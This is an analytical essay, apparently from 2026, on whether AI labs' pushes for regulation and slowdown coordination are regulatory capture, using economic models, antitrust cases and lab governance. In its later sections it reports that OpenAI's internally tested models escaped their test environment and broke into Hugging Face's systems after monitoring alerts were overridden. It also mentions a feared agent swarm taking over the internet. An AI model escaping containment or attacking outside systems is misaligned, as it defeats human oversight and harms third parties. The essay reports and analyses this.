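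OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, two months earlier. It already had the staff and money to apply for a licence, and any challenger would have had to apply for one before catching up. Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would want this kind of control over entry.

Other parts of the hearing fit the theory less well. Altman said that new laws should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models. Gary Marcus, a scientist who had criticised OpenAI for years and had no model to protect, also favoured a new agency, while IBM, an old and very large company, opposed one.

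Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI was by then much bigger and could have afforded a licence more easily, so if it had wanted licences only to keep competitors out, it had little reason to change its mind. But the reversal also counts against the view that Altman had asked for licences because the technology was dangerous, since it had not become safer in the meantime. The most likely explanation may be political, since the government that took office in 2025 was hostile to AI regulation.

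### Sacks, the investors and the open-weight developers

Anthropic's most persistent critic is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025, he replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

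In 2025 Sacks mostly attacked Anthropic's motives, but by the autumn of 2026 he was making a more precise argument about costs. In October he objected to a draft safety bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (FLOPs) as a frontier model. On 30 November, after Dario Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, Sacks wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

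The dispute over the proposed limit of 10²⁵ calculations resembles the $20 million example, with computing in place of revenue. The leading models now take about 10²⁷ calculations, or 100 times the proposed limit, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If 10²⁵ calculations cost $10 million, a $20 million compliance bill would triple the cost of a model at the limit but add only 2% to the $1 billion cost of a leading one. Computing also gets cheaper every year, so a fixed limit covers more and more companies. Sacks is right about this, whether or not he is right about Anthropic's motives.

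Venture investors make a similar argument on behalf of the companies they fund. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs many AI startups, borrowed Yandle's terms. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of leading labs as bootleggers who wanted a government-protected cartel. Gavin Baker, another investor, claimed in August 2026 that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker had heard this only from people he said he trusted, and Anthropic called it "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. Investors disagree among themselves, and Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, a well-known venture capitalist, took Anthropic's side against Sacks.

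A law that required developers to monitor how people use their models and cut off those who misuse them would shut out developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, however much they spent on compliance. A company can meet these requirements when it runs a model on its own servers, but not once it has published the model's weights. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, which published its models' weights, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. In 2025, he said that people were using dubious studies to regulate open models out of existence.

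Sacks makes this complaint too. In July 2026 he said that treating Chinese open-weight models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives his examples of Thinking Machines and Cursor, two startups that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If such models were treated as stolen, these startups would lose a free starting point, and some of their customers might then buy from Anthropic.

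The critics have interests of their own. Andreessen and Sacks come from an industry that profits when startups can grow without regulation, and Meta wanted to keep publishing its models. Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain, so that alone is not enough to discredit an argument about AI law.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They alleged an illegal agreement among competitors and asked to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would have under competition (Huamani,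 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to labs asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption from antitrust law. The Supreme Court has protected such requests since 1961, when it ruled on a campaign by railways for laws against trucking companies. It held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors from lobbying together, even to harm a rival, and it confirmed the rule in 1965 in the coal case. So a lab can legally ask Congress for rules that would raise its rivals' costs, while a private agreement between labs to delay the next model might be illegal even if they all sincerely feared an accident.

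The suit also concerns a different harm from the one Sacks describes. He accuses Anthropic of trying to keep small competitors out. A slowdown among the leading labs would instead hurt customers, and it would help small competitors by giving them time to catch up. The leading labs could still profit from it. Much of OpenAI's heavy spending goes toward a race that no lab can safely quit on its own, but if all of them cut training spending at once, each could save billions without falling behind the others.

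In his essay Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. But the requests for safety rules and an antitrust exemption are compatible. Someone who thinks the race is dangerous would want a law or an agreement to slow it, and might ask for both because neither is certain.

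In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts on whether labs need special protection to coordinate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition. A third opposed an exemption, saying the labs had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly.

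The expert who gave that last answer recommended regulation out of distrust for the labs, which counts against the view that all support for regulation is self-interested. The labs may also need an antitrust waiver less than they suggest. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several ways to work together on safety.

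### When the lab believes what it says

Sacks's accusation assumes that Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI to get laws that suit it. If so, the problem would be fairly easy to fix, because someone could eventually expose the exaggeration. A lab that sincerely believes it is the safest developer is harder to deal with. Its mission gives it a reason to want its rivals held back, because it believes that every customer or researcher who moves to it from a more careless company makes the world safer. Such a lab has both the moral motive of Yandle's Baptists and the commercial motive of his bootleggers, who are separate groups in his account.

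In the simple model, a lab weighs its mission (*M*) against its profit (*P*), with a weight *w* on the mission. Suppose a rule costs the lab $20 million and brings it $25 million in profit from customers its rivals lose. A pure profit maximiser supports the rule because it gains $5 million. A lab that cares only about its mission (*w* = 1) supports it because the rule shifts AI development to safer developers. Every lab in between supports it too, so an observer can't infer *w* from a lab's support.

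An observer learns much more when a lab supports a rule that costs it more money than it brings in. Suppose a law would make the lab wait two months before each release, which would cost it $4 billion but be worth $8 billion to the mission. Only a lab with *w* above 1/3 would support it. If the law made rivals wait as well, the lab would lose fewer customers, and a lower *w* would be enough for it to support the law.

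The governing bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic do little to prevent lobbying for laws that protect the companies' position. They exist for cases where the mission conflicts with investors' financial interests. When a law serves both, a trustee with no shares or a director who may consider only the mission will approve the lobbying as readily as an investor would, and nobody in the company has a reason to ask whether the law is fair to competitors.

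Sincerity is not much of a safeguard either, because the belief that one's own company is the safest is comfortable to hold. It flatters the staff, helps with recruitment and justifies growth. People at OpenAI and Anthropic may each sincerely believe that their lab is the safest, though they can't both be right. A lab with this belief will also tend to propose its own practices as the legal standard. A law requiring the tests it already runs would cost it almost nothing, while a rival with a different and perhaps equally good method would have to start again.

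### Which rules protect incumbents

How much a rule helps an established lab depends on the kind of rule and the kind of competitor.

| Rule | Burden on a small startup | Burden on an open-weight developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence before release | Heavy | Very heavy if the licence requires control over users |
| Liability for harm | Moderate | Heavy if it covers what other people do with the model |
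| Disclosure of tests and risks | Light | Light |
| Any of these, only near the frontier | None | None, except for the largest models |

Licensing protects incumbents most. A startup can't sell anything while it waits for approval, and its investors may not be willing to wait. Established companies often know the regulators and may help write the standards. Sacks mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing need not lead to regulatory capture. Licensing each company would protect those that already have licences, while licensing each new frontier model would mostly burden the labs that release the most of them.

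Liability, the duty to pay for harm a model causes, is closer to neutral between large and small companies that keep control of their models, because the amount owed grows with the harm instead of being the same for every company. It may even favour startups, because a company with few assets can go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid, while a company worth a trillion dollars has to pay in full. This advantage disappears if the law also requires insurance and insurers charge unknown companies more.

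Disclosure rules keep almost nobody out of the market, because writing a report on a model's risks costs far less than training the model. A large lab's report also gives its competitors free information, so supporting these rules would be a poor way for a lab to protect itself from startups.

Computing thresholds determine which developers the other rules cover. If a threshold is set near the frontier, small developers are exempt and the whole burden falls on the companies accused of seeking protection. Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Kahn, he also said that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. A threshold of 10²⁵ calculations with no other exemption would not fit that description in 2026. It could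 if it were combined with a high revenue threshold, because a small company would then be exempt however much computing it used.

President Trump's objection to the labs' proposals is almost the opposite of Sacks's. Huamani reports that Trump asked why the companies' leaders wanted rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule can't both ruin the large labs and secure their dominance. Sacks's fear applies more to light rules with a fixed cost, and Trump's to strict rules for frontier AI.

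### Whether the motive matters

Stigler's theory is about who obtains regulation, though it is easily mistaken for a theory about which regulation is bad. It is too sweeping even about who obtains regulation. An assessment published in ProMarket fifty years after Stigler's article lists overclaiming as its first weakness and cites his best-known sentence as the main evidence.

The economist Sam Peltzman, who built on Stigler's work, takes the more moderate view that a rule can make people safer and still favour large companies. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), his examples include the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large drug makers can afford far more easily than small ones. Another is the 2010 banking reform, which aimed to make banks safer but also led many small banks to close. Hardly anyone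 would conclude that companies should sell untested drugs, so the advantage to large firms is a drawback to weigh against the protection a rule provides.

The same reasoning applies to the invented law. If it costs fifty small companies $20 million each, the total is $1 billion a year. If it also lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3% to 1%, it saves an average of $2 billion a year, so the public gains even though the giant does too. If it lowers the chance only to 2.5%, it saves an average of $500 million a year, which is less than it costs, so it is a bad law even if the giant supports it for unselfish reasons.

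A lab's motives still matter in judging how far to trust its evidence. Legislators can't easily check whether the chance of disaster is 3% or 0.3%, and much of what they know comes from companies that would gain from some answers. Legislators therefore have good reason to give more weight to people without a stake, and to be most suspicious of the details that determine who pays.

Sacks and Amodei are closer than their language suggests on the most important of those details, which is which companies the law should cover. In October Sacks conceded that some of the draft bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Amodei says he wants to spare smaller firms. Raising the threshold would give both men much of what they want. But VandeHei and Allen note that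 safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts more of these models would look less favorable to the large labs, but it would also do less to address that risk.

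## The case that a mission-driven lab needs rules that bind its rivals

A lab might also want its competitors regulated because it would fall behind if it were careful and they were not. Testing takes time, and if the first company to build a very powerful AI gains far more than the second, every lab has a reason to test less than it would like. The people in charge can care about the mission, hold all the legal powers they need, and still take risks they regret unless something slows the other labs too.

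### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this worry, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

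Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any of the *n* teams is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they mind losing more, and when skill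 matters less relative to haste (a low µ).

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The last column is higher because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. This weakens the case for labs publishing what their AI systems can do. But the teams in the model cannot check each other's precautions, and much of the disclosure that people now propose is meant to allow such checks.

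A lab that only wanted AI to benefit humanity, and didn't care who built it, would have an enmity close to 0. A lab that believes it is the only careful one has a high enmity because it expects a rival's victory to go badly, so it will cut corners to win. Sincerely believing that one's own lab is the safest can therefore make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. OpenAI promised something close to this in its Charter, which said it would stop competing with a careful project that was about to succeed.

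The model has one finish line and one winner, whereas real labs release a new model every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, although some real testing also improves the product. All teams have the same enmity, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model could let it vary and add uncertainty about how safe each team is. The percentages follow from these assumptions and don't measure how dangerous the present race is, so the model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer.

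### Two labs and a penalty

A smaller game shows what a rule could do. Two labs each choose whether to delay a model for more testing or rush it out. The payoffs are invented numbers that represent everything a lab cares about, including money and its mission.

| | Lab B delays | Lab B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lab A delays** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

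A does better by rushing whether B delays (4 instead of 3) or rushes (1 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both rush and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to delay doesn't help, since each lab gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any lab that rushes. Rushing is then worth 2 if the other lab delays and −1 if it rushes, while delaying is still worth 3 and 0 in those two cases. Whatever the other lab does, each lab does better by delaying, so both delay and neither incurs the penalty.

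Any penalty above 1 would work, because a lab gains 1 by rushing in either case. In the earlier example of a delayed release, each month of delay cost investors $2 billion, so only a fine of more than $2 billion a month would deter a profit-maximising lab from rushing. Few legislatures would set fines that high, which is a reason to give regulators the power to block a model instead.

If the penalty applies only to A, however, A delays and B rushes, and A gets 0 while B gets 4. Before the law, both labs rushed and got 1 each, so the law leaves A worse off and B still rushes. A lab can therefore reasonably oppose a rule that binds only itself and support the same rule for everyone.

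### How this differs from a cartel

Two cement makers face the same payoffs if "delay" means keeping prices high and "rush" means undercutting the other. They earn 3 each at high prices and 1 each in a price war, so both would welcome a law that punished discounts. Competition law is designed to stop them from cooperating to keep prices high, because their customers gain when they compete.

The table counts only the two companies' payoffs. Together they get 6 if both delay and 2 if both rush, so they lose 4 by rushing. If the rest of the world gains more than 4 from the rush, a rule against it does more harm than good. In a price war, customers usually gain more than the sellers lose, because they save what the sellers lose and also buy more. If a rushed AI model helps criminals attack hospitals, the rest of the world may lose from the rush, and then the rule helps both the companies and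 the public.

Cooperation on safety therefore differs from collusion in who is harmed by rushing. In a price war the sellers are harmed, while in a reckless AI race much of the harm falls on people who never chose to take part. But delay also harms outsiders, including through later medicines and more expensive or weaker products. The subscribers who sued the leading labs over a slowdown in September complained of that kind of harm. The game can't determine whether accidents or delayed benefits would do more harm, and labs that would profit from a slowdown should not be the ones to decide.

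### What the labs have asked for

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading labs wrote that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this automation. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171.

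The letter is weak evidence of sincerity, because signing it required no sacrifice from a company and the signatories requested only the means to slow down. The list of signatories is more informative. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, but so did John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, one of the two startups David Sacks had named as likely victims of Anthropic's policies. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

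Amodei went further in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

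Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the outside evaluators but not to the limits on pace. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two-lab game predicts this benefit, and a critic would also expect a market leader to want it.

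Anthropic told investors much the same in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public draft of its prospectus, dated 26 October. Mowshowitz reads it as committing the company to the evaluators but treating the rest of pacing as useless unless the whole industry takes part. He also reads it as basing the business plan on recursive self-improvement and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. So Anthropic was asking for a limit on the same process it told investors it had to pursue. A lab racing reluctantly would do this, but so would one that was happy to race and expected no limit.

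OpenAI has also asked for such rules. After the Hugging Face attack, it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking for stronger requirements under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI safety. These included shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that tracks the company's promises. The website objects that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. The state's attorney general was investigating the attack, so OpenAI had reason to look cooperative, and it probably needed better shutdown controls anyway. A law would make its rivals pay for them too. But audits would also be a risk for OpenAI, because auditors could examine its recent failure.

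On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) points out that the essay gave government no role and proposed no enforcement. In the two-lab game, such an agreement is a promise to delay with no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September after an accident, which shows that it can stop for a short time. But that pause is little evidence of how long it would hold back while a competitor kept training.

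### Who would pay for Amodei's rules

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on the same day as OpenAI's essay. In it, he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a law instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe the principles in detail. The table adds Amodei's positions on state law, liability and China, with estimates of whom each one would affect most.

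| Proposal | Effect on Anthropic and other leaders | Effect on labs just behind them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess risks when training or internal use of a frontier model begins, and disclose serious incidents | Small, since much of this is already routine | Larger for a lab with few safety staff |
| Mandatory testing, with government power to block a release or a training run | Heavy, and felt first | Heavy once they reach the same level |
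| Evaluators inside the company | Small for Anthropic, which has them | A new cost |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Heavy | Depends on how the law defines "stronger" |
| Hold back models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Heavy, and felt first | Time to catch up below the threshold |
| Let states go further than federal law, and keep liability for harm | Heavy, because they have the most to lose in court | Lighter |
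| Tighter export controls, and a crackdown on copying models through their outputs | A gain | Heavy for Chinese labs and for startups that build on their models |

The waiting period would slow Anthropic more than most labs. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a new model provided all of that help, research would run at half speed while the lab waited to use it. A 90-day wait would then set the lab back 45 days, because it would do 90 days of ordinary work instead of 180 and need 45 days at double speed to catch up. A 60-day wait would set it back 30 days. The actual delay would be shorter because older models would still be helping. A lab that gets less help from AI would lose less time.

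The effect on followers depends on which model the law uses as a baseline. Stanton quotes Amodei as saying the wait should cover models "with significantly greater capabilities", which leaves the baseline open. If it were the best model in the industry, a lab that was catching up would not have to wait. If it were each lab's own previous model, followers would have to wait too, and the leaders would keep more of their advantage.

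Amodei had also considered limiting the computing that labs use for research, but he now prefers capability thresholds. Parekh notes that thresholds reward a lab for making its models safer, whereas a computing limit only slows it down. This is a good reason to prefer thresholds. They also suit Anthropic, which considers safety one of its strengths, and would suit it even better if a regulator borrowed its tests. Parekh says that combining thresholds with the power to block training comes close to requiring a licence to train, though it would spare small startups.

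Amodei's position on state law has shifted toward rules that would cost Anthropic more. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law that would leave states free to regulate matters outside the safety functions it covered. By November he wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would have asked for a single national standard, which is cheaper to meet, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complied, which is valuable to a company with so much to lose.

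The charge of raising rivals' costs fits export controls best. Restrictions on chips and on China's remote use of data centres would burden Anthropic's foreign competitors and cost Anthropic relatively little. Amodei argues that a domestic slowdown needs these restrictions to be safe, because a US law can't penalise a Chinese lab for rushing. His argument is consistent with the race model, but it also means that his safety programme includes measures Anthropic would want for commercial reasons alone.

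### The political price of asking

Anthropic's stance on safety has made it enemies in the Trump administration. In its IPO filing, the company warns investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) cites an Axios report that the company has no plans to change its behaviour. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

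Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly because investors who were warned find it harder to sue. Anthropic's warnings therefore don't show how much it expects to lose, only that its lawyers thought the danger serious enough to disclose. A firm that wanted only friendly regulation would have found it easier to stay on good terms with the government that writes it.

The stance may be becoming less risky for Anthropic, though. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that she expects them to regulate AI much more actively. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto whatever they pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic.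 The company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day the essay appeared, according to The Straits Times. Many things can move a share price in one morning, and shareholders may have doubted that Congress would act, but the rise gives no sign that they expected the stance to cost them much.

### Would a sincere lab slow down alone?

Critics reply that if Anthropic believes the race is dangerous, it can stop racing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. He also objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei partly answers the second objection in his November essay, where he tells readers not to trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

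On the first objection, whether the two-lab game favours Anthropic depends on what the lab values. It seems to, since a lab that delays alone gets 0 instead of 1, but a lab with a strong enough commitment to safety might value having one careful developer more than having two reckless ones. If delaying alone were worth 2 to it, it should delay whenever it expects its rival to rush, even without a law.

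Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate what happens when one team is more careful than the rest, but the assumptions of their race model are enough to work it out. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, which gave a 50% chance of disaster when neither knew anyone's capability. Suppose one team visibly commits to complete safety. Its rival can then win with less hurry, so the rival's best response is to raise its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls to about 12%, and the careful team still wins one race in three. But if the rival stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44%.

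With five teams, slowing down alone does much less. The chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four still have to race each other. This illustrates Amodei's argument in the November essay, where, as Stanton reports, he warned that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, however careful Anthropic and most of the others were. In reality, there are more than two serious competitors, so a lab could sincerely want to slow down and still conclude that doing it alone would achieve little.

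Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy depends on rivals responding to a good example. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a lab can set an example from second place, and that racing on both safety and capabilities is not worthwhile if even the best safety standards are still far too low.

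A lab can slow down a little on its own, without stopping, and ask for a law that requires the rest. Anthropic has done some of this. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. On the assumptions used above, the 14-day wait delays each new Anthropic model by at most about a week.

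The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and the need to keep up. Competition explains why Anthropic would not hold back for a year while others went ahead, but it is a weaker excuse for choosing 14 days over 60. The longer wait would have delayed each model by at most another 23 days, and Anthropic had just raised about $117 billion after fees. Still, even a 23-day delay could lose customers to a better model, and extra cash can't buy them back. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and the evaluators it has let into the company should be able to tell whether it does.

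## Whether a governing body has overruled the business

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was reinstated within days. The company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has since delayed at least two models, with much less publicity. There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) stopping anything.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

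On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors needed nobody's permission because the nonprofit controlled the for-profit subsidiary and investors had no vote. They acted against the wishes of investors, who had backed a company led by Altman, and of most employees, many of whom were about to sell shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

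OpenAI's board had the legal power to overrule the business but could not make its decision hold. Although nobody found a flaw in the vote or took the board to court, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors could not run OpenAI without them.

The crisis was less clearly a conflict between mission and profit. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Evidence from the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026 fits that finding. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board, said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

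If the review is right, the directors were trying to remove a chief executive they did not believe, not to refuse to release a model or turn down an investor's money. That still matters for safety, because part-time directors get most of their information from managers and can't oversee much if they doubt it.

A nonprofit board might still be able to overrule a lab under different circumstances. In this episode, the board took the most drastic step it could by dismissing the chief executive. It gave the staff hardly any explanation, and another employer was ready to hire them all. Engineers who would resign over that dismissal might not resign over a three-week delay to a model, especially if colleagues on the safety team could tell them the reason.

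### Two delayed models

OpenAI created the SSC in 2024 to make recommendations on safety. In September of that year, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. The best public account of its work since then is Kolter's court testimony of 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He also said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying a model too, and that nobody had pushed back.

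In these cases a committee of the nonprofit made decisions that delayed the models' release, and the company bore the cost. Defenders of legal control say the arrangement should work this way. Kolter gave his evidence under oath.

The public doesn't know, however, which models were delayed, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. Both delays could have happened before the recapitalisation of October 2025, when the nonprofit had more power than it has now. OpenAI was also defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, so evidence that the nonprofit could hold up a product helped its case. None of this suggests that Kolter's testimony was untrue, but it limits how much anyone can conclude from two undated events.

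The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they didn't much mind. A harder test of that authority would be a case in which the managers thought the committee was wrong and a competitor was about to release something better. Kolter described requests, although the committee can also give orders. The committee may prefer to ask before it orders, as bank supervisors tend to do, but there is no public example of an order that OpenAI's managers resisted and then obeyed.

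### The security incident of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They had also reached a few other outside services.

OpenAI had chances to stop the test earlier. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Not For Private Gain adds that after another problem on 4 July, the company made repairs and resumed this kind of testing three days later. Stopping would have delayed the company's research. As far as anyone outside the company knows, employees made the decisions to continue, and nobody overruled them.

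The committee's role after the breach is better documented. OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It was also regularly briefing the committee on new controls that slowed its research, and it promised to discuss the review's results with the committee once it was finished. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) much the same three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether, before July, anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether the committee had any role in the decisions that led to the breach.

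The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee's broader right of approval over safety in model development probably covered the testing, but it could only approve what someone brought to it. Part-time directors also could not take over from the people on call, who had to decide quickly whether an alert was serious.

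Such a committee can insist beforehand on rules for which alerts stop a test, who has to be told, and how soon. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It would be useful to know whether the SSC demanded that rule, approved it or simply heard about it, and even more useful to know whether the committee had ever examined the looser practice that came before.

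### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its own work four times in two months.

| Announced in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Explanation given |
| --- | --- | --- |
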